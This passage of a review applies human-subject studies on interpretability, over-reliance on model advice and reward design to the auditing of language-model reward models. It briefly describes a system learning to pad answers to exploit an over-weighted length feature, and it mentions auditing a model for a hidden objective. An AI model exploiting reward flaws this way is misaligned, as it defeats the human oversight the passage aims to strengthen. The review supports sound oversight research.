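An auditor who can read the list of features has an advantage over these participants. If the list includes "first-person pronouns, 0.5", the auditor doesn't have to guess that pronouns matter. This makes availability less of a problem, but the other two conditions still apply. A feature called "factual" helps only if the grader and the auditor mean the same thing by it. If the auditor can see only responses and their scores, all three conditions matter.

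### Right predictions for the wrong reasons

Popowski and colleagues also asked participants how they thought the algorithm worked. People who described it completely correctly got 97.5% of their predictions right, so applying the rule was rarely a problem. Finding the rule was much harder. Of the participants whose algorithm met all three conditions, 61% described it correctly or nearly correctly, compared with fewer than 1% of the others.

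Some participants predicted well without knowing how the algorithm worked. In the likes condition, ranking by retweets gave the same order as ranking by likes for every pair of posts, so someone who wrongly believed that the algorithm used retweets could still get a perfect score. One participant ranked shorter posts higher and was right 87% of the time, although the algorithm used the combination of likes, retweets and views. In all, 8% of participants got at least 80% of their predictions right even though their descriptions of the algorithm matched it weakly or not at all.

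An auditor could make the same mistake with a reward model. If the long answers in a sample are usually thorough, an auditor who thinks the model rewards thoroughness will predict its scores well even if it actually rewards length. Their predictions will start to fail once the system learns to write long answers that aren't thorough, and by then training will already have rewarded the padding. A better test would include cases that separate the two explanations, such as a padded answer compared with a short but thorough one. Popowski and colleagues took the same approach in their follow-up by removing the correlations between features.

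Vague explanations are harder to catch. More than 50 participants said they had added features to their theory after getting practice questions wrong. Participants with several features rarely explained how the features combined, so almost any ranking could seem to fit. An auditor who says a model rewards "accuracy, tone and some length" has the same problem. Asking for a numerical prediction, such as how many extra words would change the winner, would show whether the auditor knows how the features trade off.

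Failure at simulation is more informative than success. Slack and colleagues treat their two tasks as a minimum standard, under which a model isn't interpretable if people can't work out its output or how a small change to the input would affect it. They give the example of a defence lawyer who may want to check that a model calculated a client's risk score correctly and argue about how the score would change if some facts about the client were different.

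A lawyer who finds a mistake in the calculation has a reason to challenge the score, but an auditor mostly needs to know whether a correctly calculated score is a good one. Popowski and colleagues point out that detecting errors often requires understanding how an algorithm works internally, and that people can predict an algorithm well without this understanding. Neither they nor Lage and colleagues tested whether the people who predicted a model best were also better at noticing its mistakes.

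## Noticing when a model's output is wrong

Someone who can predict a model's output may still fail to notice that it is wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) measured both abilities in four apartment-price experiments with lay people in the United States. In two of them, the group that predicted the model best also did the least to correct a serious mistake.

### Same predictions, different displays

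Participants estimated the selling prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York, with a weighted sum to help them. The simpler version of the model had two features:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The other version kept these three numbers and added six more features, such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Four groups of participants saw either the two-feature or the eight-feature model, with its weights either visible or hidden, and a fifth group had no model. Everyone could see all eight facts about each apartment. With one exception, the researchers used only apartments for which the two versions gave the same prediction after rounding to the nearest $100,000. Differences between the groups therefore came from how the model was presented rather than how good its predictions were.

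The first experiment had 1,250 participants. They practised on ten apartments, learning the actual price of each, and then worked through twelve new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price.

The first ten test apartments were ordinary. The eleventh, the exception to the matching rule, had one bedroom and two bathrooms in 750 square feet. It had sold for $649,000, but the two-feature model priced it at $1,190,000. The researchers invented the twelfth, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The two-feature model priced it at

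3 × $350,000 + 726 × $1,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000

The second and third bathrooms account for $700,000 of that. They are worth far less in a small apartment with one bedroom, but the weighted sum has no interaction term to lower their value. The invented reward model has the same flaw, so it gives 0.4 points for every hundred words even when the answer is false.

### Good predictions and poor corrections

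The second experiment repeated the first with 750 new people and prices divided by ten, in case New York's high prices had confused participants. The table gives the average errors on the ten ordinary apartments in both experiments.

| Model shown | Error in guessing the model's prediction, first experiment | Same, second experiment | Distance of own estimate from the model's prediction, first experiment | Same, second experiment |
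|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, weights visible | $132,000 | $12,000 | $155,000 | $14,000 |
| Eight features, weights visible | $261,000 | $26,000 | $164,000 | $16,000 |
| Two features, weights hidden | $206,000 | $20,000 | $144,000 | $14,000 |
| Eight features, weights hidden | $239,000 | $22,000 | $151,000 | $14,000 |

Seeing the weights made simulation much easier with two features, but with eight features people did slightly worse when they could see the weights than when they couldn't. Participants who couldn't see the weights had only the practice examples to go on, and these apparently helped more than eight weights they had to combine themselves. As with the worksheets of Slack and colleagues, the cause may be hard arithmetic more than a limit on how many features an auditor can review.

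People who saw eight weights also followed the model least, although the researchers had not planned the analysis that showed this. Following it more closely would have helped. On the ten ordinary apartments in the first experiment, the two-feature model's average error works out at about $178,000. Participants with a model were off by $232,000 to $248,000, and those without one by $331,000.

Having a model helped people estimate the prices of ordinary apartments but made their estimates worse for unusual ones. On the eleventh apartment, people without a model came closer to the actual price than people with one. Among those with a model, people who could see its weights made larger errors than people who couldn't.

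For the twelfth apartment, too, people who saw the weights stayed closer to the model's inflated price, although the researchers had expected the opposite. The group with two visible features estimated $1.48 million on average, close to the model's prediction of $1.5 million, while the other three groups averaged between $1.25 million and $1.38 million. In the second experiment, the group with two visible features averaged $146,000 against a prediction of $150,000, and the others averaged between $122,000 and $136,000.

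The number of features had a less consistent effect. In the first experiment, it made no significant difference to how far people departed from the model on the twelfth apartment, but it did in the second (p = 0.045) and third (p = 0.001). Feature count may therefore matter for error detection, but these experiments give some reason to doubt that a short list of features keeps an auditor from missing errors, since the people who corrected the model least in the first two experiments saw the shortest list of weights.

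### Information overload and anchoring

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues proposed two explanations. One is information overload, in which the numbers on the screen distract people from the apartment's odd layout. They mean a crowded display, which is a different problem from limited working memory.

The other explanation is anchoring, in which a number that people can see pulls their own estimate towards it. Participants gave their final estimate with their guess of the model's prediction still on the screen. People who could see two weights guessed the prediction accurately, so their anchor for the twelfth apartment was near $1.5 million. People who couldn't see the weights had a lower anchor because they guessed lower, apparently assuming that the model would allow for the strange layout.

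Overload alone doesn't explain the results well. The group with eight visible weights had the most crowded screen, yet it corrected the twelfth apartment's price more than the group with two. Anchoring predicts this result, because the people who simulated the model best had the most misleading anchor.

In the third experiment, 1,000 participants estimated the prices of all twelve apartments before they learned that there would be a model. They then saw each apartment again, along with their first estimate, the model and its prediction, and gave a final estimate. This time, visible weights did not significantly reduce correction on either unusual apartment. Both explanations fit this result, since participants had already studied each apartment without distraction and now had their own first estimate as an anchor.

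The model still had a strong influence. The researchers measured it by weight of advice, the share of the distance to the model's prediction that a person moves:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

In both groups that could see the model's weights, people moved on average 0.64 of the way from their first estimate to the model's prediction. In the two groups that couldn't see the weights, the averages were 0.55 and 0.60. At 0.64, someone who first said $900,000 and then saw a prediction of $1.5 million would finish at $1,284,000. Another group saw the hidden eight-feature model's predictions labeled "Human Expert", and its average was similar, at 0.61.

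In a pilot for this experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had participants estimate one apartment's price, see the model and its prediction, and revise their estimate before moving on to the next apartment. People who saw the two-feature model's weights began to give first estimates close to predictions they hadn't yet seen. The researchers suspect that these people had picked up the model's prices per bathroom and per square foot. An auditor who studies a reward model's weights might similarly start to judge responses the way the model does, and would then have trouble noticing its mistakes.

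The fourth experiment tested a warning. All 800 participants used the two-feature model, with its weights either visible or hidden. They did not guess the model's predictions, so they had no such guess to anchor on. Half saw a red message beside each unusual apartment about its odd combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, with a request to take this into account. One of these apartments was the invented one from the earlier experiments, and the other had three bathrooms in only 350 square feet.

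| Average estimate | Weights visible | Weights hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 726 square feet, no warning (model: $1.5 million) | $1.43 million | $1.32 million |
| 726 square feet, with warning | $1.27 million | $1.27 million |
| 350 square feet, no warning (model: $1.1 million) | $1.03 million | $0.92 million |
| 350 square feet, with warning | $0.89 million | $0.84 million |

Without the warning, people who could see the weights again corrected the model less than people who couldn't. They hadn't made a guess of their own, so anchoring on one can't explain this. With the warning, showing the weights made no significant difference for either apartment.

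This is the best evidence for overload in the series, but there are other possible explanations. Some participants may have noticed the three bathrooms and accepted the price anyway because they could see how the model calculated it. A message telling them to take the layout into account would have helped them too. The experiments didn't record where people looked or how they reasoned, so we can't tell whether the cause was inattention or misplaced trust.

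Even the warned participants removed only about a third of the model's error, assuming the extra bathrooms added no value. The baseline for this estimate is $816,000, the price the two-feature model would give a 726-square-foot apartment with one bathroom. Participants saw the model's prediction in every version of this experiment, and it may also have anchored their estimates.

### How far the result extends

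The evidence about mistakes comes from only three apartments, all with too many bathrooms for their size. Participants were lay people who used an unfamiliar model for a few minutes, but an auditor who has reviewed hundreds of padded answers might spot the next one at once, whatever else is on the screen. The researchers also measured error detection by how far people moved from the model's price, which doesn't show whether they understood what had gone wrong.

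None of the later studies described here repeated the apartment experiments, but several measured what people do with wrong advice. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, found a case where showing people more of the model helped. A concept bottleneck model is a neural network that first decides which of a few named concepts are present, then computes its answer from them, in this study as a weighted sum. In one experiment, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, using a model with six concepts such as "time pressure" and "reply request". In the other, 342 people told two species of sparrow apart, using concepts such as "striped chest". The model was wrong about two of the ten items each person judged.

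When the model got an email wrong, people who saw only its answer were right 55% of the time, while those who also saw which concepts it had detected were right 68% of the time. The difference barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.047), and the bird experiment found no significant gain of this kind.

The email and apartment results seem to conflict, which may be because the studies added different information to the display. Bogani and colleagues added feature values, which a reader can check against the email, such as whether it asks for a reply. In the apartment experiments, everyone saw correct feature values, but only some people saw the weights. The results are compatible if feature values help people notice when a model has misread its input, while weights can distract them from a case that the formula handles badly. An auditor needs to catch both faults. Displaying feature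 values gives the auditor something to check if a grader marks response B's false facts as correct, but it doesn't help if the grader is right and the length weight is too high.

People paid limited attention even to values they could easily check. In a version where they could switch concepts on or off and see whether the answer changed, they altered 22% of the wrongly detected concepts in emails and 33% in bird pictures. More than a third of participants in each experiment never altered any.

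*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) reports an experiment on predicting bike demand. The average error was about 6% lower with a transparent model (108.75) than with a black box (115.90). These averages combine good and bad advice, so they don't show whether transparency helped people catch mistakes. In the apartment experiments, having a model reduced errors on ordinary cases but increased them on an unusual one.

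*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found that explanations made human raters less accurate when the AI assistant was wrong. Compared with no assistance, showing raters the assistant's judgement with evidence and reasoning cut their odds of choosing the right label by about 54%, which would lower a 50% chance of being right to about 32%. Showing the judgement with only a confidence level cut the odds by about 30%, and showing the judgement alone had no statistically significant effect. The reasoning may have persuaded raters rather than overloaded them, but the result suggests that an auditor may do worse with a written justification for a bad score than with the score alone.

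People often adopt a wrong answer once they have seen it. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants saw a model's two leading answers to questions from a low-confidence set. They adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was correct and 61% of the time when it was wrong. People who rejected a wrong suggestion answered correctly only 28.9% of the time. The study found no similar over-reliance when people answered smaller parts of a question without seeing the model's answer.

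### The order of a review

These results favour having auditors judge responses before they see any scores. In a radiology study, *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato and colleagues, 2022) found that recording a provisional answer before seeing the AI's didn't lengthen the task. Participants who did this were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with it. A short review in *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) describes the same trade-off, in which judging first reduces experts' reliance on wrong advice but also their use of good advice.

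Judging first doesn't stop people from shifting towards the AI's answer afterwards. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) studied pathology experts and found that their final estimates put a weight of 0.55 on their own independent estimate and 0.44 on the AI's. Experts moved towards the AI's suggestion whether doing so made their estimate better or worse. Under time pressure, the two weights were nearly equal, at 0.50 and 0.48.

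This shift matters less in an audit than in a diagnosis. A pathologist must settle on one final estimate, but an auditor is looking for disagreements and can keep the first verdict on record. Suppose the auditor judges A better than B and then learns that the reward model scores B at 6.3 and A at 6.1. The disagreement stays on record even if the auditor then finds the scores persuasive. An unnecessary disagreement can be resolved with a second look, provided someone takes it. The apartment pilot suggests that auditors should give all their first verdicts before seeing any weights.

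A disagreement may also come from the auditor's own mistake. On ordinary apartments, the estimates of people without a model were off by nearly twice as much as the model's, so many of the gaps between the two probably reflected the people's errors. The model's error of $541,000 on the eleventh apartment was large enough to stand out, but a reward model's faults can be much smaller. If a reward model gives length slightly too much weight, and this changes the winner only when two answers are nearly equal, a reviewer who is often unsure about such pairs won't detect the fault from a few disagreements.

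Warnings could direct attention to the cases that most need it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a second model to detect unusual inputs. For a reward model, "unusual" should probably mean unlike the responses annotators compared for its training. If the system has already learned to pad its answers, a detector based on its recent output would treat padding as normal. The experiment attached warnings only to apartments that were unusual, so it didn't test whether people ignore warnings after several false alarms.

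The researchers also suggest hiding the weights until a reviewer asks for them, though they didn't test this. They themselves used the weights to see that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms, which helped them design unusual apartments for the experiments. An audit could divide the work between two people. One would read the weights and write responses likely to expose a fault, such as a long false answer paired with a short true one. The other, who hasn't seen the weights, would then judge which response is better.

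## Finding the faulty part of a model

An auditor who notices a wrong output still has to find its cause. Several faults can explain the same bad comparison, as in the invented reward model, so the auditor has to test for each one separately, for example by scoring two answers that differ only in length.

Finding the faulty feature is harder than detecting an error, because auditors can only test features they already suspect. The fault also may not show in the cases they see. For example, if the longer answer in every sampled pair is also the better one, a model that puts too much weight on length will never pick the wrong answer because of it. The evidence comes from image classifiers, income predictions and simple simulated worlds, so applying it to language-model reward models is an inference.

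### Faults in plain view

Explanation tools are supposed to help by showing what a model relies on. One common kind, feature attribution, gives each part of an input a score for its effect on the output. For images, the scores form a heat map.

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people use heat maps to reject defective models. The 54 participants came from a university mailing list, and more than 80% reported experience with machine learning. They played quality testers at a company selling models that recognise dog breeds. For each model, they saw pictures of dogs with the model's labels and heat maps, then rated whether the model was ready to sell, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

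The study used three kinds of heat map. A Gradient map shows how strongly the output responds to a small change in each pixel. SmoothGrad averages the Gradient maps of many noisy copies of the image. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one.

Participants rated one sound model and four faulty set-ups. One faulty model was trained on random labels, another had random weights in its last layer, and a third had to label breeds it had never seen. Participants rejected these three mainly because the predicted labels were wrong, and rarely because of the heat maps, so they did not need to know what had caused the errors.

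The fourth model had learned from pictures in which each breed always had the same background, such as snow for Great Pyrenees, so it could name the breed without looking at the dog. The test pictures had the same backgrounds, so its labels probably gave participants little reason for suspicion. Here are the average ratings:

| Heat map | Sound model | Model trained on telltale backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
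| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

With Integrated Gradients, people rated the faulty model slightly higher than the sound one. For every kind of map, most participants said the maps did not highlight the part of the image they expected, yet some still recommended the model. In separate tests on a classifier of birds and dogs, the maps highlighted a background that gave away the class. So at least part of the problem was that people didn't act on what the maps showed them.

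Dog breeds are also familiar, and Adebayo and colleagues note that people might rely less on labels in a task they know nothing about. An auditor of a reward model may have to rely less on the model's output, because a score of 6.1 isn't obviously wrong the way "Chihuahua" is under a picture of a Saint Bernard.

Data scientists also accepted faults that they could see. In 2020, Kaur, Nori and colleagues, in *Interpreting Interpretability*, observed 11 of them at a large technology company as each examined a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Six used a generalised additive model, which gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results. The other five examined a model made of many decision trees, which was about as accurate. They used SHAP, a tool that divides the credit for a prediction among the features by a rule from game theory.

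The researchers tampered with the data. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which made predicted income spike at that age. They then asked participants about the relationship between age and income, and counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as finding the fault.

| Planted fault | Participants who found it |
|---|---|
| False ages of 38 | 4 of 11 |
| Three names for the same type of employer | 1 of 11 |
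| Two features with the same information about education | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours grouped into arbitrary ranges | 3 of 11 |

Participants made 11 of a possible 44 detections, even though each question named the affected feature. One participant said of the spike, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Some trusted the tools because they were public and popular. On average, participants rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

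Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience in machine learning. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were not significantly more likely to voice suspicions or to rate it less ready for use. About two thirds of all respondents thought it was ready. Only 5.6% could accurately explain the score axis on the chart for a single prediction.

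People read the additive model's charts more accurately than SHAP's and reported a lower workload with them. This supports showing each feature's contribution separately, as a weighted sum allows. But the additive model's users were no more likely to voice suspicions, so easier reading did not clearly lead to better debugging.

### Faults nobody suspects

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) studies what happens when the auditor doesn't know what to look for. In its example, an engineer checks a model that diagnoses arthritis from knee X-rays, not knowing that the model relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the image.

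They asked 200 people to rate dog-breed models on the same five-point scale, and told a randomly chosen group that the models might rely on spurious signals. Some participants saw only predictions, and others also saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores or influence rankings. TCAV measures how much a model's answer depends on a concept that the user defines with example images. Influence ranking lists the training examples that most affect the model's error on a given image. The table gives the median ratings.

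| Display | Sound model, not told | Spurious model, not told | Sound model, told | Spurious model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the people who had both TCAV and the warning rejected the spurious model. But they also rated the sound model lower than the unwarned TCAV users did, and both groups rated the two models one point apart. The warning may have made people more suspicious of every model without helping them tell good models from bad ones. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle this.

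TCAV tests only the concepts a user supplies, so it can miss a fault the user doesn't suspect. Adebayo and colleagues compared two models that estimated a child's bone age from hand X-rays, one sound and one that relied on a hospital tag. When they tested only ordinary concepts, such as the wrist and finger joints, TCAV's results for the two models did not differ significantly. The tag showed up only when they tested for it. Similarly, a heat map can't highlight a tag on an image that doesn't have one.

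Heat maps and TCAV did not reliably reveal a model's reliance on a blurred background, even when the researchers knew to test for it. Heat maps also highlighted the tag in models that didn't use it, which could lead an auditor to change a part that works.

A computer can suggest possible faults, but the auditor still depends on what the computer can find. The researchers tried cutting images into segments and treating each segment as a possible concept. This isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for stripes and blur. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may still reveal unknown signals. It proposes a way to score explanation methods but doesn't test whether people would find the fault.

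Checking a list of concepts is easier than an open search because the possible faults are already on the list. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), computer science graduate students marked which of an image classifier's concepts were spurious. Someone doing this doesn't have to think of "background" unprompted, and they know when they have finished. An open search, such as auditing a language model for a hidden objective, has no natural end.

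Readable reward features can help auditors find some faults they weren't looking for. An auditor who has never thought about flattery can still question "agrees with the user, 0.8" when they reach it. Even a long list has this advantage if somebody reads all of it. But the list can't reveal a missing feature or a grader that measures the wrong thing. Pointing people to the right feature may not be enough either. In the case of the false ages, most of the data scientists didn't question the spike.

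Finding a fault in training data can mean checking a very large number of examples. In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues switched the labels on 10% of a classifier's training images. The heat maps for these images looked much the same whether the model had learned from the right or the wrong label. The researchers also ranked the images by influence score, but finding a mislabelled one still meant checking an average of 11% of the training set, or about 950 of 8,600 images. At the same rate, an auditor looking for a bad annotation among 100,000 comparisons would have to check 11,000.

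### Faults that only some situations reveal

In reinforcement learning, a system called an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much total reward as it can. People who design a reward might know where to look for its faults. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues asked 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning to write one.

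The agent lived on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and at every step it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The goal was to avoid being hungry for as many of 200 steps as possible. Participants chose four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They also chose the learning algorithm and its settings, trained at least three agents, and submitted their best attempt at the end of an hour-long session.

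More than half of them (53%) submitted a reward function that failed to encode the task, meaning that in at least one layout of the grid, the behaviour that earned the most reward was not the behaviour they wanted. One participant chose these values:

| State | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1.0 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0.3 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1.0 |

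The best state gets the most reward and the worst state the least, which looks sensible. But an agent can earn the most by standing at the water and drinking forever, at 0.3 points per step. In the smaller of the study's two grids, the food can be nine steps away. The chance of walking that far without becoming thirsty is

0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39

On most such trips, the agent becomes thirsty before it can eat, and then loses a point at every step until it gets back to the water.

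Most participants (83%) chose rewards by ranking how good each state was, and only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time. The fault came from how the rewards combined over a whole sequence of actions, so reading them one at a time wouldn't reveal it. Information overload is unlikely to explain the mistake, because participants had only four numbers to consider. This mistake doesn't arise when a reward model scores each finished answer once, but it could when the model scores every step of an agent's work.

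Participants did notice some faults. Half of them, at least once, pointed out an error before changing their rewards, and participants tried about four different reward functions on average. Booth and colleagues did not directly measure how many people knew their final version was faulty, but participants were competing for a bonus, so they had little reason to knowingly submit a faulty one.

People may have missed the problem because of the layouts they happened to see. Of the 30 reward functions, 25 worked when food and water were in the easiest positions and 14 when they were in the hardest, so at least 11 worked in the easiest positions but failed in the hardest. The positions changed at random for each new agent, and a third of the layouts put food and water in opposite corners. Someone who trained only three agents had a (2/3)³ chance, or about 30%, of never seeing such a layout.

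Participants could also change the rewards, the algorithm and its settings at once, which made it hard to know what had caused a poor result. Among 22 people who tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked in the easiest layouts, 15 had passed over a function that did much better with at least one standard algorithm. One of them abandoned a function that scored about 138,000 with one algorithm for a function that scored about 1,000.

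Later studies gave designers a direct measure of whether a reward matched human preferences. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, introduced the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which compares a person's rankings of an agent's behaviour with those implied by the reward. If there are no ties, it is

(pairs in agreement − pairs in disagreement) / all pairs

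A reward function that agrees with the person on 12 of 15 pairs and disagrees on 3 has a coefficient of (12 − 3)/15 = 0.6. In a test with 11 practitioners on the same food-and-water task, those who saw the coefficient were 41% more likely to pick a reward function that worked well.

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave 11 practitioners the harder job of setting eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander. Everyone saw 15 pairs of video clips, an expert's preference within each pair, and the total reward each clip would earn. Six people also saw the coefficient. Landers trained on those six people's rewards touched down on the target 63% of the time, compared with 20% for landers trained on the other five people's rewards (p = 0.042). The six also reported a 30% lower workload.

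The coefficient helped designers detect errors but left them much of the debugging. A low value shows that the weights are wrong somewhere but not which one to change, and people who saw the coefficient still adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for those who didn't. It also can't reveal a fault that doesn't affect any of the chosen pairs. The study assumed that the eight features were sufficient, so it didn't test whether people would notice a missing one.

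Letting people choose which cases they see can help them test a suspicion. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), participants tried to work out which event triggered an agent's fault. Those who could request videos of particular situations did better than those who watched a ready-made summary. For six of eight participants, the right trigger became evident as soon as they asked to see it. This small study suggests that people can confirm a fault quickly once they suspect the right trigger.

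Software can also look for revealing cases. Booth's doctoral thesis, *Building Blocks for Human-AI Alignment* (2024), develops methods for finding environments that bring out a particular behaviour, and reports that viewing them helps with debugging. A similar tool for reward models could look for pairs that set two features against each other, though someone would still have to choose the features.

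### What expertise changed

In the survey by Kaur and colleagues, people with more experience in machine learning read the charts more accurately. They were also less confident in the explanations and the model, and less willing to deploy the model. But the correlations between experience and confidence were small (−0.17 for the explanations and −0.27 for the model), and the researchers hadn't planned these analyses in advance. Someone with two months' experience questioned the spike in age, while someone with four years' experience saw no problems in the rearranged charts.

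The other studies show that experts often fail, but not how much expertise helps, because they didn't compare experts with novices. Most participants in the 2020 heat-map study had experience with machine learning, and they still relied mainly on the labels. About half of the participants in the 2022 study had trained a model. Everyone in the reward-design study had a background in reinforcement learning, and more than half still submitted a faulty reward.

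These studies mostly recorded experience with machine learning, which is different from knowledge of the model's subject. A doctor might spot a dangerous medical answer that a machine-learning researcher would miss, but might not know that training can exploit a small excess weight on length. An audit could use both kinds of expert and give them a list of known faults in reward models. It should also include some sound models, to check that the list isn't making reviewers reject everything.

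## Experiments on explaining reward functions to people

Researchers have also tested how well people understand a reward function after seeing an explanation of it. These experiments are closer to an audit than tests on apartment prices or dog breeds, because participants had to work out what a system gets rewarded for. But the reward functions came from robots, simple games and small grids, so applying the results to language-model reward models is an inference.

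### More features, more workload

Sanneman and Shah followed their 2021 proposal with experiments on people, which they report in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022). They compared many kinds of explanation, using reward functions with different numbers of features. When the reward function had more features, participants reported a higher workload and understood it less well.

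Giving people direct information about the reward function worked well regardless of how many features it had, but full or nearly full information also increased workload. The next best approach was abstraction, which groups several features into one broader feature. When there were many features, abstractions were associated with lower workload and more favourable ratings from participants.

A developer can't use a trend like this to decide whether twenty features are too many, because understanding may decline gradually without a sharp limit. Sanneman's doctoral thesis, *Transparent Value Alignment* (2023), describes a wider series of experiments that also varied how many tasks a person had to do at once and how many agents were involved. These experiments showed the same trade-off between complete information and workload. Abstractions were a promising compromise, but they had to suit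 the subject, the situation and the person.

Most studies of this kind measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire covering mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how successful people felt. Researchers use different scales, such as 0 to 20 or 1 to 7, so scores from separate studies aren't directly comparable. The questionnaire measures how hard a task felt, which may not match how well someone did it.

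### Grouping features instead of dropping them

Grouping a feature with others in an explanation hides less than dropping it, because the reader loses only the differences within the group rather than the feature's whole effect. Suppose an explanation of the invented reward model saves one feature by combining "answers the question" (weight 2.0) and "facts correct" (3.0) into "helpful", and gives both the average weight of 2.5. Response A does both, so a reader predicts its score correctly. Response B answers the question but gets the facts wrong, so the reader overestimates its score, predicting 6.0 instead of 5.5.

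Someone has to decide which features to group. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2024), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, used a method that does this automatically. It looks for the grouping that maximises

I(Y;Z) − βI(X;Z)

Here X is the original feature, Z is the group it belongs to, and Y is the reward. The informativeness of the grouping, I(Y;Z), is how much a person learns about the reward from knowing the group. Its complexity, I(X;Z), is how much they learn about the original feature. Both are measured in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. β is the penalty on each bit of complexity, so a higher β produces coarser groups.

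Suppose a small map has four equally likely squares, two with a reward of 1 and two with a reward of −1. The table compares four ways to group the squares, with β = 0.5. The last column shows distortion, the average squared error of the best prediction of a square's reward from its group.

| Grouping | Complexity | Informativeness | Objective | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four squares together | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
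| Two groups, each with equal rewards | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Two groups, each with one high and one low reward | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Every square separate | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Grouping squares with equal rewards gives the best result. Keeping all four squares separate adds a bit of complexity without making the reward any easier to predict. Grouping high-reward squares with low-reward ones is as complex as the best grouping but no more useful than putting all four in one group, so the number of groups is a poor guide to how good an explanation is.

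### The grid and colour experiments

Sanneman and colleagues expected people to understand a reward function better when distortion was low, and to report more workload when complexity was high. They tested this with two tasks.

In the first experiment, participants planned a route across a five-by-five grid, where each square had a reward between −1 and 1. The rewards fell steadily with distance from the best square in one version and were random in the other. Each square is a feature that counts if the route crosses it, so a route's total reward is a weighted sum of 25 features. However, a map is much easier to scan than a list of features.

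The second task used a chart of colours. A colour's reward varied with how much blue it contained, either smoothly or in eight steps. Participants planned a route that collected coloured samples.

Participants saw heat maps that divided the squares or colours into between one and eight groups. Some groupings came from the true rewards and others from something less relevant, such as a square's column or the amount of red in a colour, so distortion varied while complexity stayed roughly constant. Fifty-one people did the grid task and 47 did the colour task, with 45 remaining in each after exclusions. Every participant saw two explanations.

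The researchers measured understanding in two ways. One was feature ranking, in which participants ordered features by importance. The score is the number of pairwise comparisons that appear in both the person's ranking and the true one, divided by the number that appear in either. If the true order is A, B, C and someone answers A, C, B, both rankings put A above B and A above C, but they order B and C differently. They share two of four distinct comparisons, so the score is 0.5.

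For best demonstration, participants drew the route they thought would earn the most. The score is

1 − (best possible reward − person's reward) / (best possible reward − worst possible reward)

If the best route earns 5, the worst earns −3 and the person's earns 3, the score is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75.

The table shows the rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1.

| Reward function | Feature ranking and distortion | Best demonstration and distortion | Workload and complexity |
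|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, rewards by distance | −0.97 | −0.63 | 0.23 (not significant) |
| Grid, random rewards | −0.83 | −0.68 | 0.53 |
| Colour, smooth | −0.47 | Weak, not significant | 0.24 (not significant) |
| Colour, stepped | −0.40 | Weak, not significant | 0.18 (not significant) |

People ranked features better when distortion was lower, for all four reward functions. The evidence that workload rises with complexity is weaker, since the correlation was significant only for the random grid. But when Sanneman and colleagues combined the two reward functions in each task and allowed for differences between individuals, complexity significantly predicted workload in both tasks. In the grid task, the fitted workload rose from about 80 with a single group to about 147 at two bits, the complexity of four equal groups.

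The size of the effect on understanding is easier to judge from the routes than from the rankings. In the grid task, the fitted route score fell from about 1 with no distortion to 0.58 at a distortion of 0.2. The fitted ranking score was only 0.35 with no distortion. Someone who orders half of the pairs correctly would score 0.33 by the formula, so 0.35 is hard to reconcile with the nearly perfect routes. The rankings show that lower distortion helped, but not how well participants understood the rewards overall.

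In the colour task, distortion did not significantly predict how good the routes were. Some people found the best route by luck even when the groups gave them no useful information. The heat map was also separate from the grid where participants drew their routes, so they had to transfer information from one to the other. A good grouping may therefore help an auditor little if they have to look it up somewhere else.

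### When a group saves work

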